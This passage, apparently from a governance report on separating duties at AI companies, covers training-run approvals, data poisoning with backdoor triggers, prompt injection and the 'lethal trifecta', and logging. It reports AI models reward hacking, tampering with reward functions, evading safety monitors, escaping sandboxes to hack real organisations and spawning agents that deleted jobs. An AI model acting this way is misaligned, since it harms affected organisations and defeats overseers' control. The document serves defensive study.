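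Employees can also end up with weaker safeguards than they intended. In an incident that ai.rud.is recounts from the Risk Report, an Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Anthropic was not logging or monitoring this employee's use of AI. Old instructions then caused the agent to start more agents with permission checks turned off, and one of these deleted many other jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the deletion. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

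Anthropic said it now has controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the permission checks. At the end of August 2026, it was also building controls on internal use to stop employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations" than those it had recently introduced. It did not describe how these controls would work. Because they target accidental use, they may only ask employees to confirm their choice, which would not stop someone who wants the weaker settings.

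A company could also stop one person from deliberately weakening the safeguards by applying them in full by default and requiring a colleague's approval for anything weaker. It could prevent an agent from giving the agents it starts more freedom than it has. Old instructions need a separate remedy, because their author may have left and nobody is requesting a change. An expiry date would help by requiring someone to approve the instructions again before an agent could keep following them.

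## Who may start or alter a training run

Restoring an old prompt does not undo what a model has learned in training. For that, an engineer has to go back to a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and train again from there. That works only if someone noticed the problem and a checkpoint from before it began still exists.

Release tests may miss a fault that nobody was looking for, so the company also needs rules about what goes into the model.

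### Seven duties and the dangerous pairs

A training run involves seven duties, which the eight-person company could divide like this:

| Duty | What it involves | Who could hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying data | Collecting the text and examples the model learns from | Prompt engineer |
| Writing environments | Designing tasks and their scoring rules | Training engineer |
| Certifying | Checking data, tasks and scoring rules before a run uses them | Safeguards engineer |
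| Launching | Starting the run with the certified files | Training engineer |
| Spending compute | Allotting processor time and checking the bill | Product lead |
| Keeping checkpoints | Storing the saved copies | Release engineer |
| Promoting the result | Choosing the checkpoint that may become a release | Training engineer nominates, product lead and safeguards engineer approve |

The worst two duties to give one person are writing a scoring rule and certifying it. Suppose the training engineer wants the chatbot to be helpful and writes a rule that awards a point whenever a simulated customer says "thank you". The model may learn to ask customers for thanks. She could easily miss this, because she knows what she meant by the rule. A colleague has only the rule to go on, and is more likely to ask how a model could score well without helping anyone. If the engineer is dishonest, that colleague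 may be the only person who can object before training starts.

Letting one person both supply data and certify it is a bad idea for the same reasons. But one person can supply data and write environments, as long as someone else certifies both.

It is dangerous to let the person who launches a training run also change it afterwards. Long runs last for weeks, and engineers adjust them along the way. Suppose a certified environment teaches the chatbot to defer to customers and makes up 1 per cent of the run's tasks. If the training engineer raises that share to 20 per cent, every part of the run is still certified, but the model may become far more obsequious than anyone intended. The certificate therefore has to cover the proportions too, and a change to a run in progress should need the same approval as a new run.

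Whoever launches runs should not be the only person who sees the bill. An engineer could start a private run that trains a model to stop refusing dangerous requests. If it used 64 processors for three days at an assumed $3 an hour each, it would cost about $14,000, which is less than 1 per cent of a $2 million monthly budget. The product lead wouldn't notice that in the total, so to find the run he would have to match every job on the bill to an approved request.

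The person who keeps the checkpoints should not be able to start or change runs, because someone who can do both could make a harmful change and delete every copy that predates it. The two-person rule for copying weights also applies to checkpoints, since they contain the model's weights. Whoever writes the scoring rules should not choose the winning checkpoint alone, because they will be inclined to pick the one that scores best on their own rules.

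This arrangement still relies heavily on the safeguards engineer, who certifies the environments, tests the finished model and gives one of the two release approvals. If she misunderstands a scoring rule when she certifies an environment, she may overlook its effects when she tests the model. A larger company could assign certification and testing to different people.

### How few documents it takes

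Anyone who can add documents to the training data can change a model without editing its code or scoring rules. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents this takes. Earlier studies assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1 per cent, which would be an impractical amount of text for a large model.

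The researchers planted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred tokens (words or parts of words) of gibberish. A model that learned the pattern would produce gibberish after the trigger.

The researchers trained models from scratch in four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. For each combination of model size and amount of text, they ran the training with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, three times each, which produced 72 models in all.

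One hundred poisoned documents failed to create a backdoor, but 250 succeeded in models of every size tested. The largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this didn't weaken the effect. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training tokens. The researchers measured success by how unpredictable the text became after the trigger. On their scale, text was noticeably degraded at an increase of 50, and the backdoored models finished training with increases above 200.

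A reviewer who reads a sample of the data would almost certainly miss poisoned documents this rare. Suppose the largest dataset, which has 260 billion tokens, consists of 260 million documents, 250 of them poisoned. If she reads 10,000 documents at random, her chance of seeing a poisoned one is about 1 per cent.

Testing the finished model may not reveal the backdoor either, because the tester doesn't know the trigger. If the trigger could be any sequence of three words from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities, and trying a million every second would take about four years. Guessing a similar phrase doesn't help much. In a second experiment, Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German when the trigger appeared, and similar-looking phrases rarely caused the switch.

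The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage of training that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they came with the trigger. The backdoor's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, regardless of how much clean data was used. This is probably the more worrying result for a company, because a model that stops refusing harmful requests from one person is more useful to an attacker than one that produces nonsense.

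This evidence comes from models of up to 13 billion parameters, which is small for a modern commercial model, and the number may not stay near 250 for much larger ones. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate the researchers couldn't predict. They also focused mainly on outsiders who plant text on the public web. An employee who can write to the dataset has an easier job because she doesn't have to hope that the company collects her documents.

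To guard against someone adding poisoned files, the company should control who can add files to a training dataset, as well as inspect the files. It can record who supplied each file, have somebody else certify the dataset, and take a fingerprint of it, as it does for a model. The training software then rejects any dataset with a different fingerprint. This stops anyone from adding documents after certification, but it doesn't stop a poisoned web page that was already in the dataset.

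Besides data, Delaney and colleagues mention corrupting the training code, the environments, the evaluations and the AI models that grade a model's answers. They warn that such sabotage could compound, since companies use current models to help train the next ones.

### The intern at ByteDance

The best-known case of an insider interfering with training happened at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had maliciously interfered with model training for a research project and that it had dismissed him in August. It also said it had told his university and industry bodies.

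Online posts claimed that the intern had disrupted more than 8,000 processors and caused losses of tens of millions of dollars. ByteDance called these claims exaggerated and said that the interference had not affected its commercial products or its large language models. It also said that he had worked on its commercial technology team, not in its AI Lab as some had claimed.

That November, Reuters cited Chinese media reports that ByteDance was suing the former intern in a Beijing court for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. The company accused him of tampering with code and making unauthorized changes.

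ByteDance did not explain in its statement which permissions the intern had used or whether anyone had to approve changes to the code. Even a company that accepts ByteDance's account of his guilt should ask why an intern could alter code that other people's training jobs depended on. Requiring a colleague's approval for changes to shared code would have cost little compared with the damages ByteDance sought.

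This sabotage was also easier to discover than poisoning, because researchers whose jobs keep failing have a reason to investigate, while someone who poisons a model wants the run to finish normally.

### Anthropic's month without changes

Training can also go wrong when nobody intends harm. In August 2026, Anthropic described one such problem in its own training, reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. For example, a coding task that checks only whether the tests pass may teach a model to tamper with the tests.

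In February 2026, Anthropic's staff noticed during reinforcement learning that Mythos Preview was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. It had apparently learned this in environments that did mention one. It was also gaming a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding too many caveats.

Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, discarding three days of training, and then changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again. A team that kept only the last 48 hours of checkpoints could not have gone back that far.

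By then, Anthropic had an automated system that reviewed every environment before and during a run. The company began building such tools after Claude Sonnet 3.7, whose tendency to reward hack it had discovered only late in training. But a person still had to judge each environment the system flagged, and by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them.

Anthropic also discovered that a fraction of runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If a scoring program can read that reasoning and marks the model down for planning to cheat, the model may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to cheat without writing the plan down. Anthropic tries to keep the reasoning out of the score to avoid teaching models to hide what they are doing. It traced the accident to several misconfigurations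 in the software that runs its production environments, and blamed other problems on messy code that had built up over time.

In April 2026, Alex Mallen and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, criticized Anthropic for repeatedly making this mistake, which they said showed that its processes were inadequate. Anthropic's explanation largely supports them. Any company might miss one misconfiguration, but several in the same shared software suggest that no one was responsible for certifying it. Reviewing environments one at a time wouldn't have caught the fault, because an environment can be correct while the shared software passes the wrong text to the scorer.

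That month, Anthropic began a freeze of roughly a month on all changes to its production environments. The teams responsible for environment quality and monitoring rebuilt the shared software, and the owners of individual environments tested and repaired their own. Rewards and environments must now follow an agreed specification, and technical measures make accidental training on reasoning less likely. Anthropic also rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass certification again before another run could use it.

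During the freeze, it flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in production for faults such as reward hacks, broken tasks and misconfigurations, and reinstated them only after they were repaired. Either the earlier review had missed these faults or someone had let the environments through anyway.

Anthropic admitted that in some cases its automated monitors had correctly flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers dismissed the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

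The owners wrote and repaired the environments, the monitors raised objections, and a human reviewer could overrule those objections. Anthropic did not say who the reviewers were, who certified the repaired environments, or whether an owner could dismiss a flag on her own work. The last question matters most because an owner knows the environment best and can often explain why a flag is wrong, but she also wants the environment back in the run. She should be able to argue her case to someone else, who then decides.

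Anthropic is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag and expects to work more closely with owners to make its monitors more precise. This closer work should reduce false alarms, but it could also give owners more influence over what counts as a false alarm, so someone else should make the final decision.

Dismissing a flag could also require two people, though one is enough to uphold it, as with stopping a release. Suppose monitors flag 120 environments, of which 80 are really flawed, and a reviewer wrongly dismisses a fifth of those 80, leaving 16 flawed environments in training. If a second person independently checks each dismissal and makes the same mistake equally often, about three remain. The second person would have to check at most 56 cases, made up of the 16 wrong dismissals and up to 40 false alarms.

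### What flawed environments can teach

Anthropic trained a model comparable to its Opus line on 80 real environments of this kind to find out how much damage they can do. Models had exploited some of them during actual runs, and reviewers had found the rest exploitable. Anthropic then tested the trained model on simulated cybersecurity tasks, in which another language model made up the result of every action the trained model took.

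The model broke out of its simulated sandbox (the isolated space meant to contain it) and attacked simulated companies. In other tests it was willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on building a bioweapon to satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations.

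The flaws in the 80 environments were ordinary mistakes in writing tasks, not sabotage, yet their effects spread well beyond those tasks. So a reviewer has good reason to reject an environment for a loophole that looks trivial.

The experiment concentrated flawed environments that would normally be mixed with many sound ones, so a production model would presumably learn less from the flaws. Anthropic also has a stake in its suggestion that better quality control may have prevented worse incidents. But it also acknowledges that the remaining flaws may have contributed to the summer's incidents, in which its models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

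After those incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and added a classifier to detect escape attempts. Most of its reinforcement learning had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments still needed human review.

### A safety case as permission to train

Anthropic's certificates cover the parts of a training run, while OpenAI wants to approve the run as a whole, based on a safety case. Google DeepMind requires the same kind of structured argument before some releases.

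OpenAI's first safety framework limited further training. According to MediaNama's *OpenAI to establish a Safety Advisory Group for reviewing frontier AI models* (2023), staff would rate the risk that remained in each model after safeguards, and OpenAI would stop developing any model that scored above "high". Leadership made the decisions, but the board could veto them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, and counted training and fine-tuning as development.

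In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). It delayed its largest planned run for longer, while it used smaller runs to test its safeguards and gather evidence of how the models behaved.

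On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. The guidelines recommend that both AI agents and people review the training data, that automated graders never see a model's reasoning, and that developers keep transcripts in storage that nobody can overwrite, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and conceded that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

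Making a safety case for a training run is difficult partly because training changes the system. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) ties a safety case to deploying a system in a given context. An airline's engineers can make that case for an aircraft that already exists, but before a training run the resulting model doesn't exist yet, so its developers have to argue from the training environments, the containment, the monitoring and the behaviour of earlier checkpoints.

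Approval for a training run should probably extend only to a stated checkpoint, where the team would test the model and make the case again before continuing. A new batch of environments or an unexpected jump in the model's abilities should end the approval early, because the team didn't consider either when it first made its case.

By November, OpenAI had listed safety cases among its new processes and said it required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. Its Control Room service already blocks research jobs from starting unless they are linked to an approved safety case. This check can confirm that someone approved the case, but not that its argument is sound.

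### Who would approve the case

According to thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the September guidelines named three approvers: the research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist. They also called for "pre-mortems", in which people imagine that the run has failed and explain why, to bring out dissent. Thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff as approvers, so that the power to refuse isn't concentrated at one level of management.

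The three signatures are probably a weaker safeguard than they seem. The research lead presumably wants the run to happen, so that signature is closer to a request than an independent approval. The Chief Scientist is senior enough to refuse but also has a stake in the company's research progress, so the safeguard depends largely on the Head of Safety.

OpenAI reorganized its safety teams in July 2026. Gizmodo, citing Wired, reported that Saachi Jain had become interim head of safety systems under Mia Glaese, a vice president who also led alignment research. According to aidatumpoint's newsletter piece *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reported to Mark Chen, the Chief Research Officer. If that is right and the structure hasn't changed, the safety approver ultimately answers to the head of research. Chen had said that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", and an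 approver sometimes has to resist that kind of pressure.

The approver may still not give in. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the same leadership, and Jain publicly explained what was wrong with it. But a company shouldn't have to rely on the courage of one person whose manager wants the run to start. At least one approver should report to someone outside research, and any of the three should be able to refuse.

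OpenAI does have people outside that chain of command. OpenAI said that its Safety Advisory Group may review decisions about whether the protections at each stage are sufficient, and that the board's Safety and Security Committee may oversee those decisions. The word "may" doesn't specify who decides whether a particular case goes to either body. The company could settle this by listing the runs that must always be referred, such as any run larger than the previous one.

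Outsiders now also have a role in the process. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors in November and described their first evaluations as "complementing our safety cases". One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months to examine training data and records of interventions in training, partly to assess the claim that training did not reward models for undermining their developers. Apollo will publish its conclusions, but it is not one of the approvers.

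### Clearing an alarm during a run

A run with an approved safety case can still go wrong, and the people watching it may have little time to decide whether to stop it. At OpenAI, alerts about likely violations of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. Help Net Security reported that the teams are expected to pause the activity unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive.

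This rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, and it is sound even though a pause can be expensive. Stopping a run that uses 10,000 processors for a day would waste $720,000 at the same assumed price of $3 an hour. Discarding three days of training, as Anthropic did, would waste $2.16 million, not counting any harm the model might do in the meantime.

On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached the internet. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

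The weak point of the 30-minute rule is that anyone who can declare a false positive can keep a run going. Three teams receive the alert, but it is unclear whether all three must agree to dismiss it or the research team can dismiss it alone. If the research team can act alone, the people who most want the run to continue could make the same mistake as Anthropic's reviewers.

The eight-person company can apply its rule for stopping a release to training runs too. Whoever is on call can pause a run alone, but clearing the alert takes two people, neither of them the training engineer who launched the run.

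## Who may give a model tools and network access

The OpenAI model that reached the internet during training in September 2026 did so through an unintended gap. More often, a company deliberately gives a model access by attaching a tool. A language model produces only text, so a separate program carries out any tool request in that text and returns the result. To do so, the program usually has to log in to a database, a mailbox or some other service. The model therefore gains whatever access the tool's credential (the password, key or token) allows, regardless of the tool's name.

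At the eight-person company, the tools engineer builds a tool called "look up an order", which needs one table of the customer database. She gives it an account that can read and change all 60 tables, because that account already exists. Only her code prevents the model from accessing the other 59. If she leaves in a "run any query" option from testing, the model can read and change the whole database, and a colleague who saw only the tool's name would have no reason to object.

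### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (1988), by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes how someone can use a program's permissions without being granted them. A company that rented out computer time had a compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run. The compiler had permission to write to a protected directory, where it recorded statistics. Customers could also name a file for its debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The customer had no permission to change that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions.

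The "deputy" is a program that acts for several parties and has permissions from more than one of them. It is confused because a request does not specify whose permission should apply. Hardy's remedy was to make the requester supply the permission along with the file name, so that customers could name only files they could already write to.

An AI agent with its own database account can reveal data to people who aren't allowed to see it. Suppose a marketing assistant at the chatbot company can't access customer records but can talk to the support agent, which can. She asks it which customers complained about refunds last month, and it gives her their names. The database permissions are all set correctly, and the log shows an ordinary query by the agent's account. She may not realize she has bypassed a restriction.

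The company can fix this by having the agent query the database with the permissions of whoever is asking, so the assistant would be refused. This arrangement has its own problems when agents act under people's accounts.

Limiting an agent to the permissions of the person using it helps less when the instruction comes from something the agent reads. A customer's email might tell the agent to forward other customers' details. If an employee with full access has asked the agent to summarize her inbox, the agent has her permissions when it reads that email. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection. The compiler in Hardy's "The Confused Deputy" received file names and program code separately, but a model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it can mistake one for the other.

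### Four duties

Kok Tin Gan, the co-founder of the security company NyxLab, described the task as governing what authorities agents have and "which actions require approval", as reported by Chan (2026), in *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*. For tools, that approval covers at least four separate decisions:

| Duty | Who could hold it | What that person has to establish |
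|---|---|---|
| Building the tool | Tools engineer | The code does what its description promises |
| Approving it for the organization | Safeguards engineer | The tool is safe enough for some agent to use |
| Connecting it to a particular agent | Product lead | This agent needs it, and it is safe alongside the agent's other tools |
| Granting the credential | Access administrator, with the consent of whoever is responsible for the data | The account can reach only what the tool needs |

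The tools engineer should not grant a tool's credential, because she would be setting the limits on her own code. Even with good intentions, she may choose a broad account to avoid asking for more access later. The access administrator doesn't share her deadline and can ask why a tool for looking up orders needs permission to change them.

Approving a tool and connecting it to an agent are the two duties companies most easily merge. A calendar tool may be safe for an assistant that books meetings but unsafe for one that answers strangers' emails. Whoever approves the tool for the organization has no particular agent in mind, so connecting it to one requires a second decision.

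Approvals also go out of date. The company can tie its approval to one version of a tool it runs itself, as it does for a model. It can't do this when the tool runs on another firm's machines, because that firm can change the code at any time. A narrow credential is better protection in that case, because it still limits the tool after the code changes.

Google recommends adapting an agent's permissions to each request, within the limits of least privilege. For example, an agent filling in a delivery form would receive the customer's address but not her payment history. Google makes the companies that use models responsible for this control, rather than those that create them. A company that buys access to a model therefore can't assume that its supplier has divided these duties.

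Google also wants users to approve any action that changes their data or acts on their behalf. This lets the user catch an agent's mistakes, but it does not separate duties, because the user who approves the action is usually the one who requested the work. Anthropic acknowledges that frequent approval requests can also make users pay less attention to what they authorize, according to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026). Anthropic's coding product limits in advance which files and network connections the agent can use, so that it can ask for approval less often.

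### Two approvals and no one for the pair

An AI agent is open to data theft if it has access to private data, takes in untrusted content and can send data out, a combination the programmer Simon Willison called the "lethal trifecta" in 2025. An attacker can put an instruction in the untrusted content that gets the agent to collect the private data and send it to him. Willison doubted that filters could solve this, because an attacker can keep trying until something gets past a filter that catches 95 per cent of attacks.

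The three conditions often come from different tools. At the chatbot company, the safeguards engineer reviews a tool that looks up customer records. It can't change a record or contact anyone outside the company, so she approves it. The following week, while she is on holiday, the training engineer reviews a tool that fetches web pages. He approves it because it has no access to company data and can't fill in forms.

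Each reviewer is right about the tool they reviewed. The product lead then checks that both tools are on the approved list and adds them to the support agent, but nobody has approved using the two together. The agent can now read private records and take in text from strangers' websites. It can also send data out, because requesting a web page transmits the page's address, which can contain other text.

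Labeling each tool with whichever of the three conditions it creates is more practical than asking reviewers to be more thorough. More thorough review wouldn't fix the problem, because 20 approved tools make 190 possible pairs, most of which will never be used together. With labels, software can check the combined conditions whenever someone connects a tool to an agent. It blocks any agent that would have all three until a second person has reviewed the whole set of tools. Li and colleagues studied the same kind of limit on the roles an employee can hold.

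A stricter company could refuse every agent that can read strangers' text, read private records and send information out, but it would lose some useful ones, since an assistant that reads and answers email easily meets all three conditions. A less restrictive rule, based on the agent's history, allows all three kinds of tool. Once the agent has read both a stranger's text and a private record in one conversation, the software stops it from sending anything out without a person's consent.

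Both rules fail if agents can pass messages to each other. An agent that reads the records could send them to another that browses the web, and neither would have all three labels. The company has to combine the labels of all agents that can communicate with each other, much as Simon and Zurko group one person's accounts under a single actor.

Willison's conditions also cover only data theft. An agent that reads strangers' emails and can delete customer records may do serious damage without sending any data out, so the company needs a separate rule for tools that change or destroy data.

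### Administrators and users

Large companies usually manage tools through connectors, which are ready-made links between an AI product and an outside service. Many connectors use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for offering tools to models. A program that offers tools through MCP is called an MCP server.

Under rules Anthropic published in 2025 for the Team and Enterprise versions of Claude, only an organization's owners could make a custom connector available to its members. Each member then signed in to the outside service personally, so Claude could reach only what that member could. This separated approval of the connector from the credentials used with it, and avoided Hardy's problem in its simplest form, because the marketing assistant could not use anyone else's access.

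Members, however, decided which of the available connectors to use in a conversation. An owner might approve a connector for company documents in March and one for outside websites in June, and a member could then use both together without asking anyone. This was convenient, and harmless for many pairs of connectors, but it let the person who wanted the result decide alone which approved tools to combine.

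Microsoft gave administrators more control over which tools an agent could combine. In Power Platform, the product family that includes its agent builder Copilot Studio, they could sort connectors into business, non-business and blocked groups. Nobody could then build an agent that used both a business and a non-business connector. Copilot Studio also reached MCP servers through connectors, so the same rules could cover them.

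This rule would have stopped the product lead's support agent if the customer database had been in one group and the web tool in the other. But the groups are based on the kind of data a connector handles, so an administrator could reasonably put customer records, incoming email and outgoing email all under "business". An agent with those three connectors would satisfy the policy and still meet all of Willison's conditions. To prevent this, the administrator would have to sort the connectors with dangerous combinations in mind, which soon becomes awkward with only two usable groups.

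### An internet connection nobody checked

Network access is the broadest tool a company can give a model, and can be the least visible, because a model may have it without anyone attaching a tool. This happened in tests Anthropic disclosed on 30 July 2026. The company regularly measures its models' hacking skills by having them retrieve hidden text from a simulated network. The security company Irregular built some of these test environments.

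*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the models in their prompts that they had no internet access. But the connection was open because of what Anthropic called "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". During several tests, models running with reduced safeguards gained unauthorized access to outside organizations' real systems.

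Two companies divided the duties. Irregular configured the environment and Anthropic wrote the prompt describing it, but neither noticed that the prompt didn't match the configuration. Anthropic later listed checks that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely, including testing every route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs as they happened. It added that both companies could have read the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. When two organizations can both do a check, each can easily assume that the other is doing it.

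The earliest of the three incidents happened in April and went unnoticed for about three months. The affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had not detected anything either. Anthropic began to look only after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations and started reviewing 141,006 test runs. It had identified all three incidents by 24 July, about a day after the review began.

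Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk tests live, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Such a sample can easily miss rare events, and the three incidents involved only six runs. A random sample of 5 per cent of the transcripts would have had a 1 − 0.95⁶, or about 26 per cent, chance of including at least one of the six, and the reviewer would still have had to recognize the problem. A live monitor would have had plenty of time to notice it, because each run involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

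The July review missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while collecting material for an outside investigation. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Irregular had built the environments in all four.

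The US congressman Greg Casar (2026) asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs of these environments and "who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them". He had asked the company related questions in August and complained that its reply did not address them. Casar is a critic of the company, but his question about responsibility is the right one to ask about separation of duties. Anthropic had written that it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible. That is a sensible attitude towards a supplier, but outsiders can't learn from it who was supposed to check the connection.

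Even Anthropic's own accounts differ on how much the configuration was to blame. In July the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it had concluded that the models had also acted recklessly and reasoned in a biased way, discounting evidence that the systems they reached were real. It still believed that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Someone still had to check the open connection, although better-behaved models would have made it less harmful.

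Irregular was the outside testing firm in incidents involving Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The causes were not all the same, since OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Even so, a company that hires a respected supplier may be reassured by the supplier's other customers, who may all be relying on it in the same way.

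### Who has to check now

At the end of August, Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration. Its new rules for outside testers require cyber evaluations to run without internet access by default. The only connection allowed is to the model's API, and the API keys must stay outside the test environment.

Anthropic addressed the rules to the testers, so they presumably must verify this configuration before every evaluation. But Anthropic didn't specify who should do it, and the testers' organization often builds the environment too. If one engineer at the partner both sets up the network and certifies it, that is the arrangement Clark and Wilson warned against in 1987.

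A better division would have the partner configure the environment and someone at Anthropic test it. A small program inside the environment would try to contact a server that Anthropic owns, and the evaluation could start only if the attempt failed. The tester would also need to confirm from outside that the server was running, because if it were down, the attempt would fail even if the environment had network access. Repeating the test during the evaluation would catch a setting that somebody changed after the start.

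Other checks clearly belong to the partner. Before a run, it should have the model look for weaknesses in the environment, under close human supervision and without internet access. It should also confirm that the task has a solution, because agents that can't complete a task often try other routes and may go outside the permitted scope.

Checking that a test environment is sealed doesn't help when the test needs the internet. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions online during a test for which the institute had deliberately given it access. For such tests, Anthropic will work with the tester to decide whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes beyond its scope. This at least involves two organizations in the decision, but Anthropic didn't specify whether either could refuse.

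Approving particular destinations is safer than approving the whole internet, but still imprecise. According to Exame, Anthropic warns in its guidance for managed agents that permission to connect to a destination isn't limited to the operation the company had in mind. If the tools engineer lets an agent reach a file-sharing site to download a manual, the agent may also be able to upload a customer list there. The approver therefore has to consider everything the site allows, and Anthropic advises companies to review these permissions regularly.

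A written instruction to stay within bounds can't replace limits on a model's tools and network access. In November 2026 Anthropic published the results of Siren, an evaluation of whether six of its models would use resources outside the permitted environment to finish routine tasks. Claude Mythos 5 did so in 25.8 per cent of the scenarios, and the newest models in between 0.6 and 1.6 per cent. Stating the rules reduced the attempts. The researchers had deliberately weakened the environments and turned off the usual safeguards, so these figures don't estimate how often models do this in ordinary use, but they do show a large improvement. However, evaluators may run a test thousands of times, and at a rate of 0.6 per cent, 10,000 runs would include about 60 violations.

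Monitoring also needs some independence from the model. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, the live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, reliably caught this behaviour. Another set, which read the models' reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. A model's reasoning can't change a record of network connections in this way, so whoever verifies the configuration should rely on that record first.

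Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR can see transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, whom Anthropic has allowed to share confidential information. The agreement, announced on 9 September, runs for eight weeks and can be extended. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on incidents, though it can require narrowly defined redactions, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

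METR's investigation of the hacking incidents is the best chance of a public answer to Casar's question, because METR can ask Anthropic employees who they thought was checking the connection. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* noted that this investigation is separate from the report METR published on 5 November about Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

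## Who may read the logs, and what outsiders can check

METR can investigate Anthropic's hacking incidents only because the company kept transcripts of its test runs. If the staff under investigation could have edited those transcripts, METR would see only what they chose to leave in. Any later check, by a colleague or an outsider, therefore depends on who controlled the log before the check began.

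An AI company keeps three kinds of log, and each needs different readers:

| Log | Example of an entry | Who needs to read it | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff actions | The release engineer copied a model at 10:32 with the product lead's approval | Log auditor | An engineer erases the record of her own change |
| Model actions | The support agent searched the orders table, then requested a web page | Tools engineer, and whoever is on call | Customers' details end up in a technical record |
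| Users' conversations | A customer asks about a refund and the chatbot answers | A reviewer with an open case | Staff read them out of curiosity |

In practice the three kinds of log overlap. When the support agent looks up an order, the record of its action may include the customer's name and address, in which case the engineer who debugs the tool also reads private data. When an engineer asks an in-house model to change a file, the conversation is also a record of what a member of staff did. If a company decides who may read a log based on which program wrote it rather than what it contains, it will probably let the wrong people read some logs.

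Google wants companies to log an agent's actions, tool use and reasoning so that others can audit them. As with agents' permissions, it gives this job to the companies that use models, not those that create them.

### Five rights over a log

"Access to the logs" can mean permission to read them, export a copy, alter or delete entries, or switch the logging off. AU-6(7), an optional part of NIST's catalogue, has organizations specify what each role may do with audit records. It mentions reading, writing, executing, appending and deleting, but not exporting, so a company has to add that.

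It should do so, because exporting is much more dangerous than reading. A reviewer at the eight-person company can read 240 conversations in a working day, at 30 an hour. At 600,000 conversations an hour, one day's exported log contains 14.4 million. The company also has no record of who opens the copy once it is on her laptop.

Nobody needs the right to alter a log entry. If an entry is wrong, someone can add a correction after it, so later readers can see both versions.

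Somebody has to delete old log entries to save storage and keep promises to users. A program that deletes everything past a certain age is safer than a person who chooses what to delete, and deleting anything earlier should require two people.

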